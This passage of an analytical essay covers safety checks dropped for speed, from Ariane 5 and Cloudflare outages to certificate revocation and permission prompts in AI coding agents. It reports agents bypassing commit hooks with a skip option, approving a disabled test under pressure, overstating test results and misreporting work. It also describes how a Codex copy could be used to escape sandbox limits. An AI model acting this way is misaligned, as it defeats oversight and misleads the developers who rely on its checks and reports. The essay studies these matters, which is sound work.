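Suppose a team runs selected tests before merging each change and the full set every night. Developers submit 200 changes a day, 8% of which would fail the full set, and the selected tests catch 95% of those. Of the 16 faulty changes a day, the selected tests stop about 15 and miss an average of 0.8. When the nightly run fails, engineers can find the faulty change by running the failing test on the version halfway through the day's merges, then halving the remaining range each time. With about 200 changes,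 this takes around eight runs. Repairing the fault is a nuisance, but it never reaches customers if no release goes out before the nightly run.

After 20 working days the team will have seen about 320 faulty changes and 16 misses, enough to estimate that the true miss rate is between roughly 3% and 8%. The programming team in the first section could not make a similar estimate, because its agent did harm only once in 50,000 actions. Selection works well for software tests partly because tests fail so often.

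Selection also needs reliable tests. If many of the recorded failures are flaky, the model learns to predict false alarms, and part of the time budget goes to running the least reliable tests.

### How often AI agents weaken tests

Coding agents now write tests as well as programs, and people often complain that the agents remove failing tests. *Introducing Consort* (2026), which presents a system for enforcing tests on agents, says it is well documented that agents disable or delete tests to make a test suite pass, but does not report how often this happens.

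*Claude Code* (2025), a practitioner's first-hand account, describes a commit hook, a script that runs before each commit, meant to reject any commit with disabled or failing tests. The AI coding tool Claude Code "would regularly bypass" it by adding an option that skips the hook. The article gives no count of these bypasses.

GitLab's bug report *The go-test pre-commit hook is red on a clean checkout* (2026) explains how a bad hook encourages contributors to skip it. The hook ran the whole project's tests whenever a commit changed code written in Go. Four groups of tests hit a ten-minute limit, and three of them contained nothing that the commit had changed. The only ways to commit the change were to skip every hook, which the project's rules forbid agents to do, or to skip the test hook alone. According to the report's title, the hook "trains agents to bypass it", though the report does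 not record an agent doing so. The check was both slow and unreliable. One proposed repair is a simple form of test selection, in which the hook runs only the tests for the parts of the program that the commit touches.

Direct counts suggest a milder problem. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents on 504 programming steps that called for new tests. The agents edited test files in 445 of the steps and never added a marker to skip a test. By the rule of three, the true rate is probably below 0.6% per step, but that estimate assumes the steps were independent, and they came in chains of three on the same code.

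Human developers in Kim and colleagues' 15 systems disabled tests in about 0.8% of commits, which would amount to about four cases in 504. I would not conclude that agents are more careful, because the human developers were maintaining old projects full of broken and flaky tests, while the agents were mostly working on clean exercises that gave them little reason to disable anything.

Real projects don't clearly show agents weakening tests more than humans do, either. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison of 6,582 pull requests made with agents and 3,122 made without detectable agent help. Tests appeared in 43% of the first group and 40% of the second. When code and tests changed together, agents added tests more often than humans did, and modified or deleted existing ones less often. Deleting a test can be legitimate, so the comparison doesn't show which group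 weakened its tests more.

*Nothing Breaks* (2026) searched 9,659 changes that agents made to CI and release scripts for any that weakened signature verification, which confirms that a software package really comes from its publisher. Only 23 of the changes mentioned this check, and none removed it or stopped it from blocking. The researchers had induced this behaviour in the laboratory, and with so few cases the real rate could still be as high as 14%.

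Pressure from a colleague can lead an AI agent to approve weakening a test it was told to protect. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulated release of a word game in which Claude Opus 5.5 had instructions not to allow changes to the tests. A simulated colleague wanted to disable a failing test to ship on time. Opus refused, because that would have left the puzzle checker with no tests. The colleague then proposed disabling only the failing line, with a note pointing to a ticket for later, and Opus approved. This was a single run, but the motive was clearly the schedule, and human developers often make the same compromise and then forget to reverse it.

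A person often decides whether the server tests an agent's work at all. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, studied 9,427 pull requests by agents and found that occasional contributors were more likely than core developers to merge them without running any CI checks. The records can't show whether the occasional contributors were in a hurry, trusted the agent or worked on projects with poor tests.

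Tests can also run and pass without checking much. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that existing tests ran only 27% of the changed lines in agents' pull requests to Python projects, compared with 61.5% for Java. These figures reflect the projects' old tests as much as the agents' behaviour, but they mean that passing tests often provide little evidence about the new code.

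Agents also use mocks more often. Mocks are simple stand-ins for other parts of a program, such as a pretend payment service that always accepts the card. A test that uses one is fast and reliable but cannot reveal a fault in the real service. In projects with high agent activity, *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found mocks in 36% of the agkents' commits it compared, against 28% of other developers'. Mocks are often good practice, so the difference is only weak evidence that the agents' tests check less.

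The tests that agents write for themselves can be nearly uninformative. *FeatureArc* (2026) compared them with tests hidden from the agents. In matched comparisons, the code passed the hidden tests about 53% of the time when the agent's own last test had passed and 48% of the time when it had failed. Agents often dismissed their failed tests, which did little harm because the tests were so poor but would be harmful if the tests were good.

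Reports of testing also need checking. In 13 of 32 reviews of agents' work, *AgentLens* (2026) found claims of successful checks that were overstated or impossible to verify, some of them made after an explicit failure. Agents did better in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), which ran each of 14 set-ups 12 times. Most never reported the job as done after taking a shortcut, and two did so twice.

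*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions, the largest such collection, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of the episodes and misreported its own work in 23%. Both shares were growing even as episodes became rarer overall. We can't tell from this study how often agents disable tests, because it has no category for disabled tests and its method depends on developers complaining in the conversation. If an agent disabled a test and the developer didn't notice, the data would not include it.

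## Software checks dropped to save computing time or page-loading time

Software developers rarely disable a test because it is slow, but slowness played a larger part in several other decisions that engineers have explained publicly. The builders of a rocket left a number unchecked to limit the load on its computer, Google dropped a security check that delayed web pages, and Microsoft lets developers' files open before its antivirus program has scanned them. Engineers at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, accidentally removed a safeguard while rewriting a program to use less computing time.

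### The unprotected number on Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after the engine ignition sequence began, it lost all information about its direction, swung off course and broke up. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the trouble began with a number too large for the space the software had reserved for it.

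The rocket had two identical guidance units, one active and one on standby, each with a computer that calculated direction and speed from motion sensors. The software converted a number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit format, which can't hold anything above 32,767. A program can protect such a conversion by checking the number first and, for example, substituting the highest value that fits. This conversion had no protection, so the oversized number caused an error, and the computer was designed to shut down after any error. The standby unit had shut down for the same reason about a twentieth of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

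People on the project told the board that they had not protected every conversion because the guidance computer had a maximum workload target of 80%. They had analysed the code, found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they reasoned that each value either had a physical limit or stayed far below the maximum, but this was wrong for one of them, the horizontal bias.

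The horizontal bias depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. On Ariane 4, the older rocket that used practically the same unit, the flight path kept the value within range. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, which pushed the value out of range. The board found no evidence that anyone had used flight-path data to analyse the unprotected variables, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification.

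Protecting four of the seven variables was a way of choosing checks by risk, which I find hard to fault in principle. The board's public report gives no figure for the processor time the other three would have needed, so we can't tell whether the 80% target really ruled them out. The faulty calculation belonged to a routine that aligned the sensors before launch and was useless after lift-off. Stopping it at lift-off would have freed computing time in flight and prevented the accident. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could restart an interrupted countdown without repeating an alignment of 45 minutes or more. They had needed this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but its builders kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

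Partners at several contractual levels had made the decision together, so it was known within the project. But the board found no reference in the source code to a justification for protecting four conversions and leaving three unprotected. The project also had so much documentation that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

A realistic test could still have exposed the mistake. The project had planned to include the real guidance units in its full-flight simulations, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead. The engineers gave technical reasons, including that the simulator worked in 6-millisecond steps and the unit in 1-millisecond steps. The board accepted these arguments but thought the decision was risky. When investigators later ran the unit's software with the real flight path, it failed in the same way.

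The board blamed specification and design errors in the software. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, disputed that conclusion and analysed the accident as a system engineering problem. Leaving out the protection was safe only if an assumption about the flight path held, and nobody tested that assumption again when the rocket changed. The board recommended that outside reviewers judge the substance of the arguments behind such decisions, rather than check that a verification had been done, and that engineers give the documents justifying the code as much attention as the code itself.

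### A processor limit lost in a rewrite

Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors. Its web application firewall compares each request with a list of rules and can block an apparent attack before it reaches the customer's site. On 2 July 2019, one new rule used up the processing capacity that handled web traffic on Cloudflare's servers worldwide, and visitors to its customers' sites saw an error page for 27 minutes. In *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, Graham-Cumming (2019) recalled a colleague telling him that the company had lost 80% of its traffic.

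The rule contained a search pattern, part of which matched any text, then any text again, then an equals sign and more text. If a search program's first attempt to match such a pattern fails, it tries other ways of dividing the text between the first two parts. Matching "x=x" takes 23 steps, and matching "x=" followed by 20 x's takes 555. Graham-Cumming's figures fit the formula n² + 7n + 15, where n is the number of x's after the equals sign, so 1,000 x's would take about a million steps.

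The firewall once had a protection against excessive processor use by such patterns. A few weeks before the outage, engineers removed it by mistake while rewriting the firewall to use less processor time. Like the counter at Knight Capital, the protection was lost during work on something else, and nobody had decided that it was too slow. Cloudflare's tests missed the loss because they checked whether the rules blocked the right requests and did not measure processor use.

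Cloudflare had also given up another check for speed, this time deliberately. It normally released new software first to its own employees, then to some non-paying customers, then to three test locations that also served paying customers, and finally to everyone, which could take days. Firewall rules skipped these stages so that Cloudflare could respond quickly to new attacks, and they reached nearly every machine in just over two seconds. But the faulty rule was a minor, non-urgent change in a trial mode that blocked nothing. The team had handled 476 rule changes in the previous 60 days, about eight a day, and the written procedure allowed even routine ones to go out worldwide at once.

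I think the lack of a staged release mattered more than the missing processor limit. In a staged release, the rule would probably have overloaded only the servers that Cloudflare's employees used, and somebody would have withdrawn it before it reached a customer.

To end the outage, the engineers had to switch off the entire firewall. That took five minutes after someone proposed it, partly because the outage had locked them out of their control panel. The firewall then stayed off for about 45 minutes while they confirmed the cause, although Cloudflare's other protections kept working. Within days, the company had restored the processor protection and inspected all 3,868 rules. It also planned to release rules in stages, except when responding to active attacks.

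### The testing tool that Cloudflare switched off

More than six years later, Cloudflare caused another outage by switching off a testing tool. On 5 December 2025, it was hurrying to protect customers against a serious weakness in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Engineers began increasing how much of each request the firewall held in memory for inspection, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned it off. The resulting outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

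Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a reliability engineer's commentary, points out that the tool had in a sense become saturated. That is a performance problem of a kind, but the pressure came from the urgent repair, and Cloudflare said it turned the tool off because the tool wasn't needed at the time and had no effect on customers' traffic.

The absence of the tool did no harm, but the command that turned it off exposed an old bug. Cloudflare had an emergency switch for disabling a faulty firewall rule, and nobody had ever used it on a rule that started another set of rules. The program correctly skipped the rule, then crashed when it tried to read the rule's results, which didn't exist. A newer version of the program, written in a different language, did not have the bug.

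Engineers had been releasing the larger memory setting gradually, but they turned off the tool through a configuration system that reached the whole network within seconds. The staged releases planned in 2019 were for firewall rules, and this was a configuration setting. Cloudflare was still reviewing the configuration system after a longer outage on 18 November. Removing a check can feel like a smaller change than adding something, which may be why the engineers used the faster system.

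By spring 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, the company was releasing most configuration changes in stages and reversing them automatically when they caused problems. If a program can't read its new configuration, it now keeps the last one that worked where possible. Otherwise it fails open or closed, as engineers have chosen for that case. The bot-detection component, for example, fails open, because Cloudflare considers this much better than downtime. A ticket seller under attack from bots might prefer it to fail closed, and Cloudflare said in December that some services would probably let customers choose.

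### Why Chrome stopped asking about revoked certificates

Web browsers have failed open for much longer, and this helped to convince Google that one of their security checks wasn't worth its delay.

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to the bank. An organisation called a certificate authority issues it. A thief who steals the matching secret key can impersonate the bank until the certificate expires, which in 2012 could take several years. The authority can revoke the certificate early, but this helps only if browsers find out. All major desktop browsers therefore asked the authority over the internet whether it had revoked the certificate, often using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

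*Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on the ImperialViolet blog by the Google engineer Adam Langley, reports that a successful OCSP check took about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average. A minority of checks must therefore have taken much longer than a second. The checks also revealed to the certificate authority which sites people were visiting.

If no answer came, the browser accepted the certificate, because requiring an answer would have blocked legitimate connections. A hotel's wifi network, for example, often requires guests to log in on a secure page while blocking all other traffic, including messages to the authority, so the login page could never have opened. The authority's servers could also break down. If browsers had required an answer, an attacker who overloaded those servers could have made large numbers of websites unreachable.

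Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, handled about 340 billion of these requests a month at its peak in 2025 (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). If one in 1,000 had gone unanswered and every browser had required a reply before connecting, users could have faced up to 340 million refused connections a month.

But failing open made the check nearly useless against a real attack. To exploit a stolen key, an attacker must intercept the victim's traffic, for example by running a fake wifi hotspot. The same attacker can block the browser's request to the authority, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate. Langley compared the check to a seat belt "that snaps when you crash", because it nearly always ran normally but could be blocked during an attack.

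Ralph Holz disagreed, arguing on a mailing list that OCSP would still work unless the attacker controlled the victim's gateway to the internet. Langley (2012), in *State of SSL-brokenness*, replied that it was hard to imagine an attacker who could intercept the traffic to a website but not the OCSP messages, since the victim's internet provider carries both and a larger network can divert traffic to itself. GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* also defends the check, on the grounds that not all attackers can get into such a good position.

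Langley addressed the remaining attackers in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). An attacker close to the website's servers can attach an OCSP answer from before the revocation, since these answers typically stay valid for days. An attacker who controls the site's traffic can also obtain a new certificate, because authorities often test ownership by looking for a special page on the site. I find this mostly convincing. The check may have stopped a few clumsy attackers, but it delayed a huge number of ordinary connections. Langley conceded that revocation checking makes more sense for signed programs sent by e-mail, because someone who can e-mail a victim usually can't block the victim's OCSP messages.

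Google announced in February 2012 that it planned to remove the online check for revoked certificates from Chrome, and by 2014 Chrome had been skipping it by default in most cases for some time. Google instead sent each copy of Chrome a list of revoked certificates through the browser's update system. An attacker can block these updates too, but has to keep blocking them from the time of the revocation, which is much harder than blocking a single online check during the attack. Speed and privacy were both motives, but the decision also depended on how little protection the check offered.

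### Local lists and certificates that expire sooner

Chrome's list was never complete. Google had hoped to include the revocations that mattered for security and leave out the administrative ones, but certificate authorities mostly did not separate the two. *CRLite* (2025), from Mozilla, which makes the rival browser Firefox, reports that recent versions of the list held about 35,000 of four million revocations, or 1%. Google selects the entries, so they probably cover more than 1% of the danger. But roughly half of all revocations have no stated reason, so nobody can reliably pick out the ones that matter for security.

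Mozilla found a way to send users the complete list of revoked certificates. The certificate authorities' own lists total about 300 megabytes, too much for every user to download daily. Mozilla compresses the same information to an average of 300 kilobytes a day, using two tables. Roughly, the first flags every revoked certificate but also some valid ones, and the second corrects those mistakes. Mozilla can prepare the corrections in advance because public logs record the certificates that authorities issue. Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours and looks up each certificate on the user's computer.

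Firefox still runs the check before connecting, but it has already fetched the information, which is the slow part. OCSP requests had delayed connections by a median of 100 milliseconds. As the local list took over 80% of revocation checks, the median time to set up any secure connection fell by 29%, from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Firefox became both faster and safer, but this took Mozilla years. An earlier design that it tested in 2020 used too much bandwidth.

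A local list is always slightly out of date. *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) from the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree their rules, gives an authority up to 24 hours to publish a revocation. Firefox updates its list every 12 hours, so a stolen key could remain usable for a day and a half or slightly longer. This is no worse than before, when an old OCSP answer could be valid for several days.

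The same ballot made OCSP optional for certificate authorities. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. Aas gave privacy as the main reason and the effort of running the service as another, but did not mention slow page loading.

Langley had suggested in 2014 that the lasting solution would probably involve certificates that expire within days. A browser can check an expiry date against its own clock, so there is practically no delay and no message for an attacker to block. If a thief steals a key at a random moment in a certificate's life and nobody revokes it, the thief can use it for half that life on average:

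| Lifetime of the certificate | Average time a stolen key stays usable |
|---|---|
| 398 days, the maximum until March 2026 | 199 days |
| 200 days, the maximum since then | 100 days |
| 90 days, the default at Let's Encrypt | 45 days |
| 47 days, the maximum from March 2029 | 23.5 days |
| 160 hours, an option at Let's Encrypt | 80 hours |

The maximum certificate lifetimes come from the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which passed with no votes against. The ballot lists the performance of status checks among several reasons for shorter lifetimes. According to the ballot, a page with content from many sites may have to wait for dozens of status responses, and some of those requests will time out.

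Let's Encrypt has offered the 160-hour certificates to everyone since January 2026, but it had no plan to make them the default, according to *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026). In July 2026 the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Site owners have some reason to hesitate, because if the software that renews a 160-hour certificate breaks and nobody repairs it within days, browsers will warn visitors away from the site.

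### How long Kubernetes waits for an answer

Anyone who runs a check over a network has to decide how long to wait for it. In Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, the length of the wait and whether to fail open or closed are ordinary settings. Before Kubernetes starts or changes a program, it can send the request to a separate checker, called an admission webhook, which allows or rejects it. Gatekeeper, the tool that fails open by default, works this way.

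Kubernetes waits ten seconds by default for a check to respond, and its *Dynamic Admission Control* documentation encourages users to choose a short wait. If the time runs out, a setting called the failure policy determines whether Kubernetes rejects the request ("Fail") or lets it through ("Ignore"). The default is "Fail", according to the slides for a talk called *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks*, but add-on suppliers can choose differently for their own checks. KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*, which documents an older version of one such add-on, gives "Ignore" as its default and tells users to change it if they want to be sure that the check always runs.

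A long webhook timeout can stop new programs from starting. Red Hat's bug report *VPA webhook timeout prevents all pods from starting* describes this problem in a webhook that adjusts how much memory and processor time programs get. Its timeout was set to 30 seconds instead of the expected 10. *Custom webhooks*, a guide from the hosting company SysEleven, advises customers to shorten the timeout when the policy is "Ignore".

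That is sensible advice for keeping programs running, but it can reduce coverage considerably. Consider a checker that answers 99.9% of requests within ten seconds and 97% within one second. Under the "Ignore" policy, cutting the wait from ten seconds to one raises the share of unchecked requests from 0.1% to 3%. On a busy day, when perhaps only 60% of the answers arrive within a second, 40% of requests go through unchecked. The engineer who made the change may have seen it only as a way to speed up the system, and nobody would complain, whereas under the "Fail" policy Kubernetes would reject those requests and colleagues would soon complain.

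Some users can avoid a check without changing either setting. If an administrator configures Kubernetes to send only items with a certain label to the webhook, a user who controls the labels can skip the check by changing one. The Kubernetes documentation recommends selecting items by label only for voluntary checks.

### Opening files before scanning them

Windows has a built-in way for software developers to defer antivirus scans. Microsoft Defender, its antivirus program, normally makes a program wait while it scans each file the program opens. Building a large program can require opening tens of thousands of files. If a build opens 50,000 files one after another and each scan takes 2 milliseconds, the scans add 100 seconds. Developers often avoided this delay by excluding whole folders or programs from scanning. Microsoft's *Dev Drive* (2023) acknowledged this practice when it introduced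 an alternative.

A Dev Drive is a storage area that a developer sets aside for software development. In performance mode, Microsoft Defender lets programs open files on the drive immediately and scans them afterwards. Microsoft claimed that build times improved by up to 30%, but that figure includes the benefit of a faster file system, so we can't tell how much came from deferring the scans.

Microsoft's *Protect Dev Drive using performance mode* says that the mode is faster "but with less protection", though much safer than excluding a folder, which stops the scans altogether. The loss of protection depends on what happens between opening a file and scanning it. Defender can still remove an infected file before it does any damage if a program only reads it, but if the developer runs the file, it may copy passwords before the scan finishes.

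Performance mode is on by default when a developer creates a Dev Drive. This is a clear improvement for developers who used to exclude the whole folder from scanning, but those who had accepted full scanning get a weaker check when they move the same files to the new drive, perhaps without realising it. Administrators can switch the mode off across a company, and the Windows security settings show which drives use it.

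## Permission checks in AI coding agents

A coding agent that needs permission for a command waits for its user to answer, which takes seconds if the user is watching but can take an hour if the user is away. By comparison, scanning a file before it opens delays a Windows developer by a few milliseconds. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code started with nearly all permission prompts turned off, and in August Anthropic began replacing the prompts with an automated check by default. The motive is clearer here than in most of the earlier cases, because some developers have told researchers that they skip or barely read the prompts to save time.

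### The prompt and its four answers

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can read project files and run simple look-up commands, such as listing a folder, without approval. It needs approval to edit files, use the network or run most other commands. A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation has the title "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands), the description "Run the test suite" and the command itself, `npm test`. The user can approve the command, approve it and not be asked again about commands that start the same way, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse.

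Choosing "Don't ask again" saves an allow-rule in a settings file, and the rule applies to every later session in the same project. Like the marker that disables a software test, the rule has no end date. Permission to edit files, by contrast, lasts only until the session ends.

The position of the wildcard determines how much a rule allows. A rule for `git log *` covers commands that display a project's history, while `git *` covers every Git command, including those that delete branches. A rule saved from a prompt covers only what the prompt displayed. Users can also write rules by hand, including nearly unlimited ones, such as a rule that allows any Python program to run.

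Users can also change the permission mode for the whole session. One mode lets the agent edit, move and delete files inside the working folder without asking. Another, called bypass mode, skips nearly all prompts. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the first interactive session in bypass mode opens with a warning, and the user must accept responsibility for what happens. Claude Code records the acceptance and normally doesn't show the warning again. Anthropic tells people to use this mode only in isolated environments, where the agent can't damage the rest of the computer.

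Claude Code's bypass mode originally kept one last prompt, for commands that would delete something like the user's whole home folder. A later version added a setting that removes that prompt too. The setting's name includes "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS", so users are unlikely to turn it on by accident.

### How many people avoid the prompts

Anthropic published its first approval rate in March 2026, and Anthropic followed it in August with much fuller figures:

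| What Anthropic measured | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts approved | 93% | reported March 2026 |
| Permission prompts approved | 97% | reported August 2026 |
| Plans rejected | 39% | reported August 2026 |
| Active command-line users with a hand-made allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% | June 2026 |
| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | reported August 2026 |
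| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% | reported August 2026 |

Many of the hand-made rules were very broad. Anthropic writes that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of users with rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. Otherwise, about half of them did, or roughly a quarter of all users. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

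The 62% is less alarming than it looks, because it counts someone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a project's tests the same as someone who turned off every prompt. The 25% is more worrying, but it counts sessions, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of it. Some of those sessions presumably ran in isolated environments, as Anthropic recommends, though Anthropic doesn't say how many.

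### The same shortcuts in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, a technical limit on what the agent can access. According to OpenAI, the sandbox determines where the agent can write and whether it can use the network, and a separate approval policy determines when it must ask permission to go beyond those limits. Because the agent can work freely inside the sandbox, it needs to ask less often.

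*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, illustrates automated permission checks with 10,000 agent actions from the company's own use. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720, about one action in 14, would have interrupted a user in manual mode. Under Auto-review, a second Codex agent judged those 720 instead. It refused seven, and the first agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so the work stopped for a person only three times.

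Codex users saw fewer permission prompts but found the same ways to avoid them. Some switched to Full Access mode, which has no sandbox, and a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python". One settings file always allowed the agent to start another copy of Codex with its protections off, so the agent could have escaped its limits by handing the job to the copy. OpenAI gives no percentages comparable to Anthropic's. The in-house settings it published in *Running Codex safely* now allow only sandboxed modes, so staff under those settings can't choose Full Access.

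Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), users of these agents often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions that they could not inspect or control very well.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them (28%), the agent's actions had been approved automatically. According to the study, users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. These 80 reports are the closest thing to a count of incidents in which users had removed a check to save time, although some of the users may have had other reasons. The 28% figure doesn't show that automatic approval made problems more likely. If about a quarter of all sessions run without prompts, about a quarter of problems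 would occur in those sessions even if automatic approval had no effect.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through the prompts by reflex. That may well be true, but the rate alone is weak evidence for it, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands. OpenAI's automated reviewer also approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox, though it refused 90% of the overeager actions in a synthetic test.

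The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is harder to interpret. Rejections fell from seven in 100 prompts to three. Allow-rules should have raised the rejection rate as they spread, because they remove routine commands from the prompts and leave the more doubtful ones. Perhaps the agents improved, users paid less attention, or the people who rejected most switched to another mode. Anthropic may also have counted differently the second time.

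As a contrast, Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of plans. They do this by choosing "No, keep planning" and then telling the agent what to change, so most rejections are probably revisions unrelated to danger. Still, they show that people read plans. Plans come up far less often than commands and describe the work in terms the user already knows.

### What developers say they do

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

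Developers who carefully reviewed their agents' code were hardly more careful about the commands those agents ran. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This matters because the finished code won't show whether a command deleted a database or sent a password elsewhere while the agent was working.

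Developers who knew about the risks reported less careful review. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. People who follow such news may be more honest about their habits. But developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure someone, also reported less careful approval than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

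All these answers are self-reported, and the sample is not representative. The researchers received 583 submissions, mostly through social media and referrals, and discarded almost two thirds, many because the respondent had completed a long questionnaire implausibly fast.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Yet 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the other answers and suggests that people overstate how careful they are.

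The interviews give the clearest evidence of motive. One developer, who sometimes goes straight to bypass mode, said that prompts defeat the point of being faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another often approves requests without much thought because they are rushing to deliver. A third, describing a deadline three hours away, said "I'm not going to read anything", though they were talking about reviewing the agent's work in general. Three people can't show how common the motive is, but they were describing their own behaviour, whereas the German survey of factory interlocks mostly recorded safety staff's opinions about other people's behaviour.

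*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes similar experiences at companies that have adopted Anthropic's automated check. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated "babysitting" approval prompts, but the company thought it too dangerous to let them skip permissions entirely. One engineer had begun building a substitute that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they are probably satisfied with it.

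### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic tested whether people who read a permission prompt would recognise a dangerous command, which surveys can't show. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did nothing.

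The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the remaining numbers follow:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the tester and auto mode to approve each command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding people like these testers to auto mode would therefore have raised the catch rate by only about half a percentage point.

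Testers' attention also seemed to fade. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may tend to click faster than the others, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command. Fatigue is still the most likely explanation, given how many developers report it.

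With so many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two points either way, but the set-up raises larger doubts. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and may reasonably have assumed that the organisers would prevent serious harm. A developer whose company's database was at risk would probably look harder. On the other hand, the test commands were clearly dangerous, and many real ones are harder to spot. Anthropic also makes the product that performed better, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands each side would have stopped.

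People caught a much higher share of unauthorized actions in another experiment, which helps show how much the circumstances matter. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an imaginary assistant for a day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

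The two percentages aren't directly comparable. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and there were only 18 of them. A user might also welcome some of the unrequested actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved. But the result suggests that people can do much better than 13.6% when the requests are few and easy to understand. Prompts from coding agents often don't meet those conditions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 31 reports in which the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

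Yan also tested a version in which a model handled eight of the actions and asked people only about the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. People blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions. Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten did not appear to make them more careful, possibly because 18 were already too few to tire anyone.

Permission prompts save time only if people catch enough of the harmful actions. Yan's participants needed about eight seconds per prompt. Suppose the programming team from the first section, whose agent takes 1,000 actions a day, had to answer prompts for 72 of them, the same proportion as in OpenAI's example. This would take nearly ten minutes a day, not counting the time the agent spends waiting. Without checks, the team loses an average of 48 minutes a day to harmful actions. If all of those actions are among the 72, people who catch 60% of them save about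 29 minutes, so the prompts are well worth having. People who catch 13.6% save only six and a half minutes, so the team loses time overall. A developer who clicks through every prompt and concludes that prompts are useless is right only about prompts used that way.

### Serious harm in real sessions

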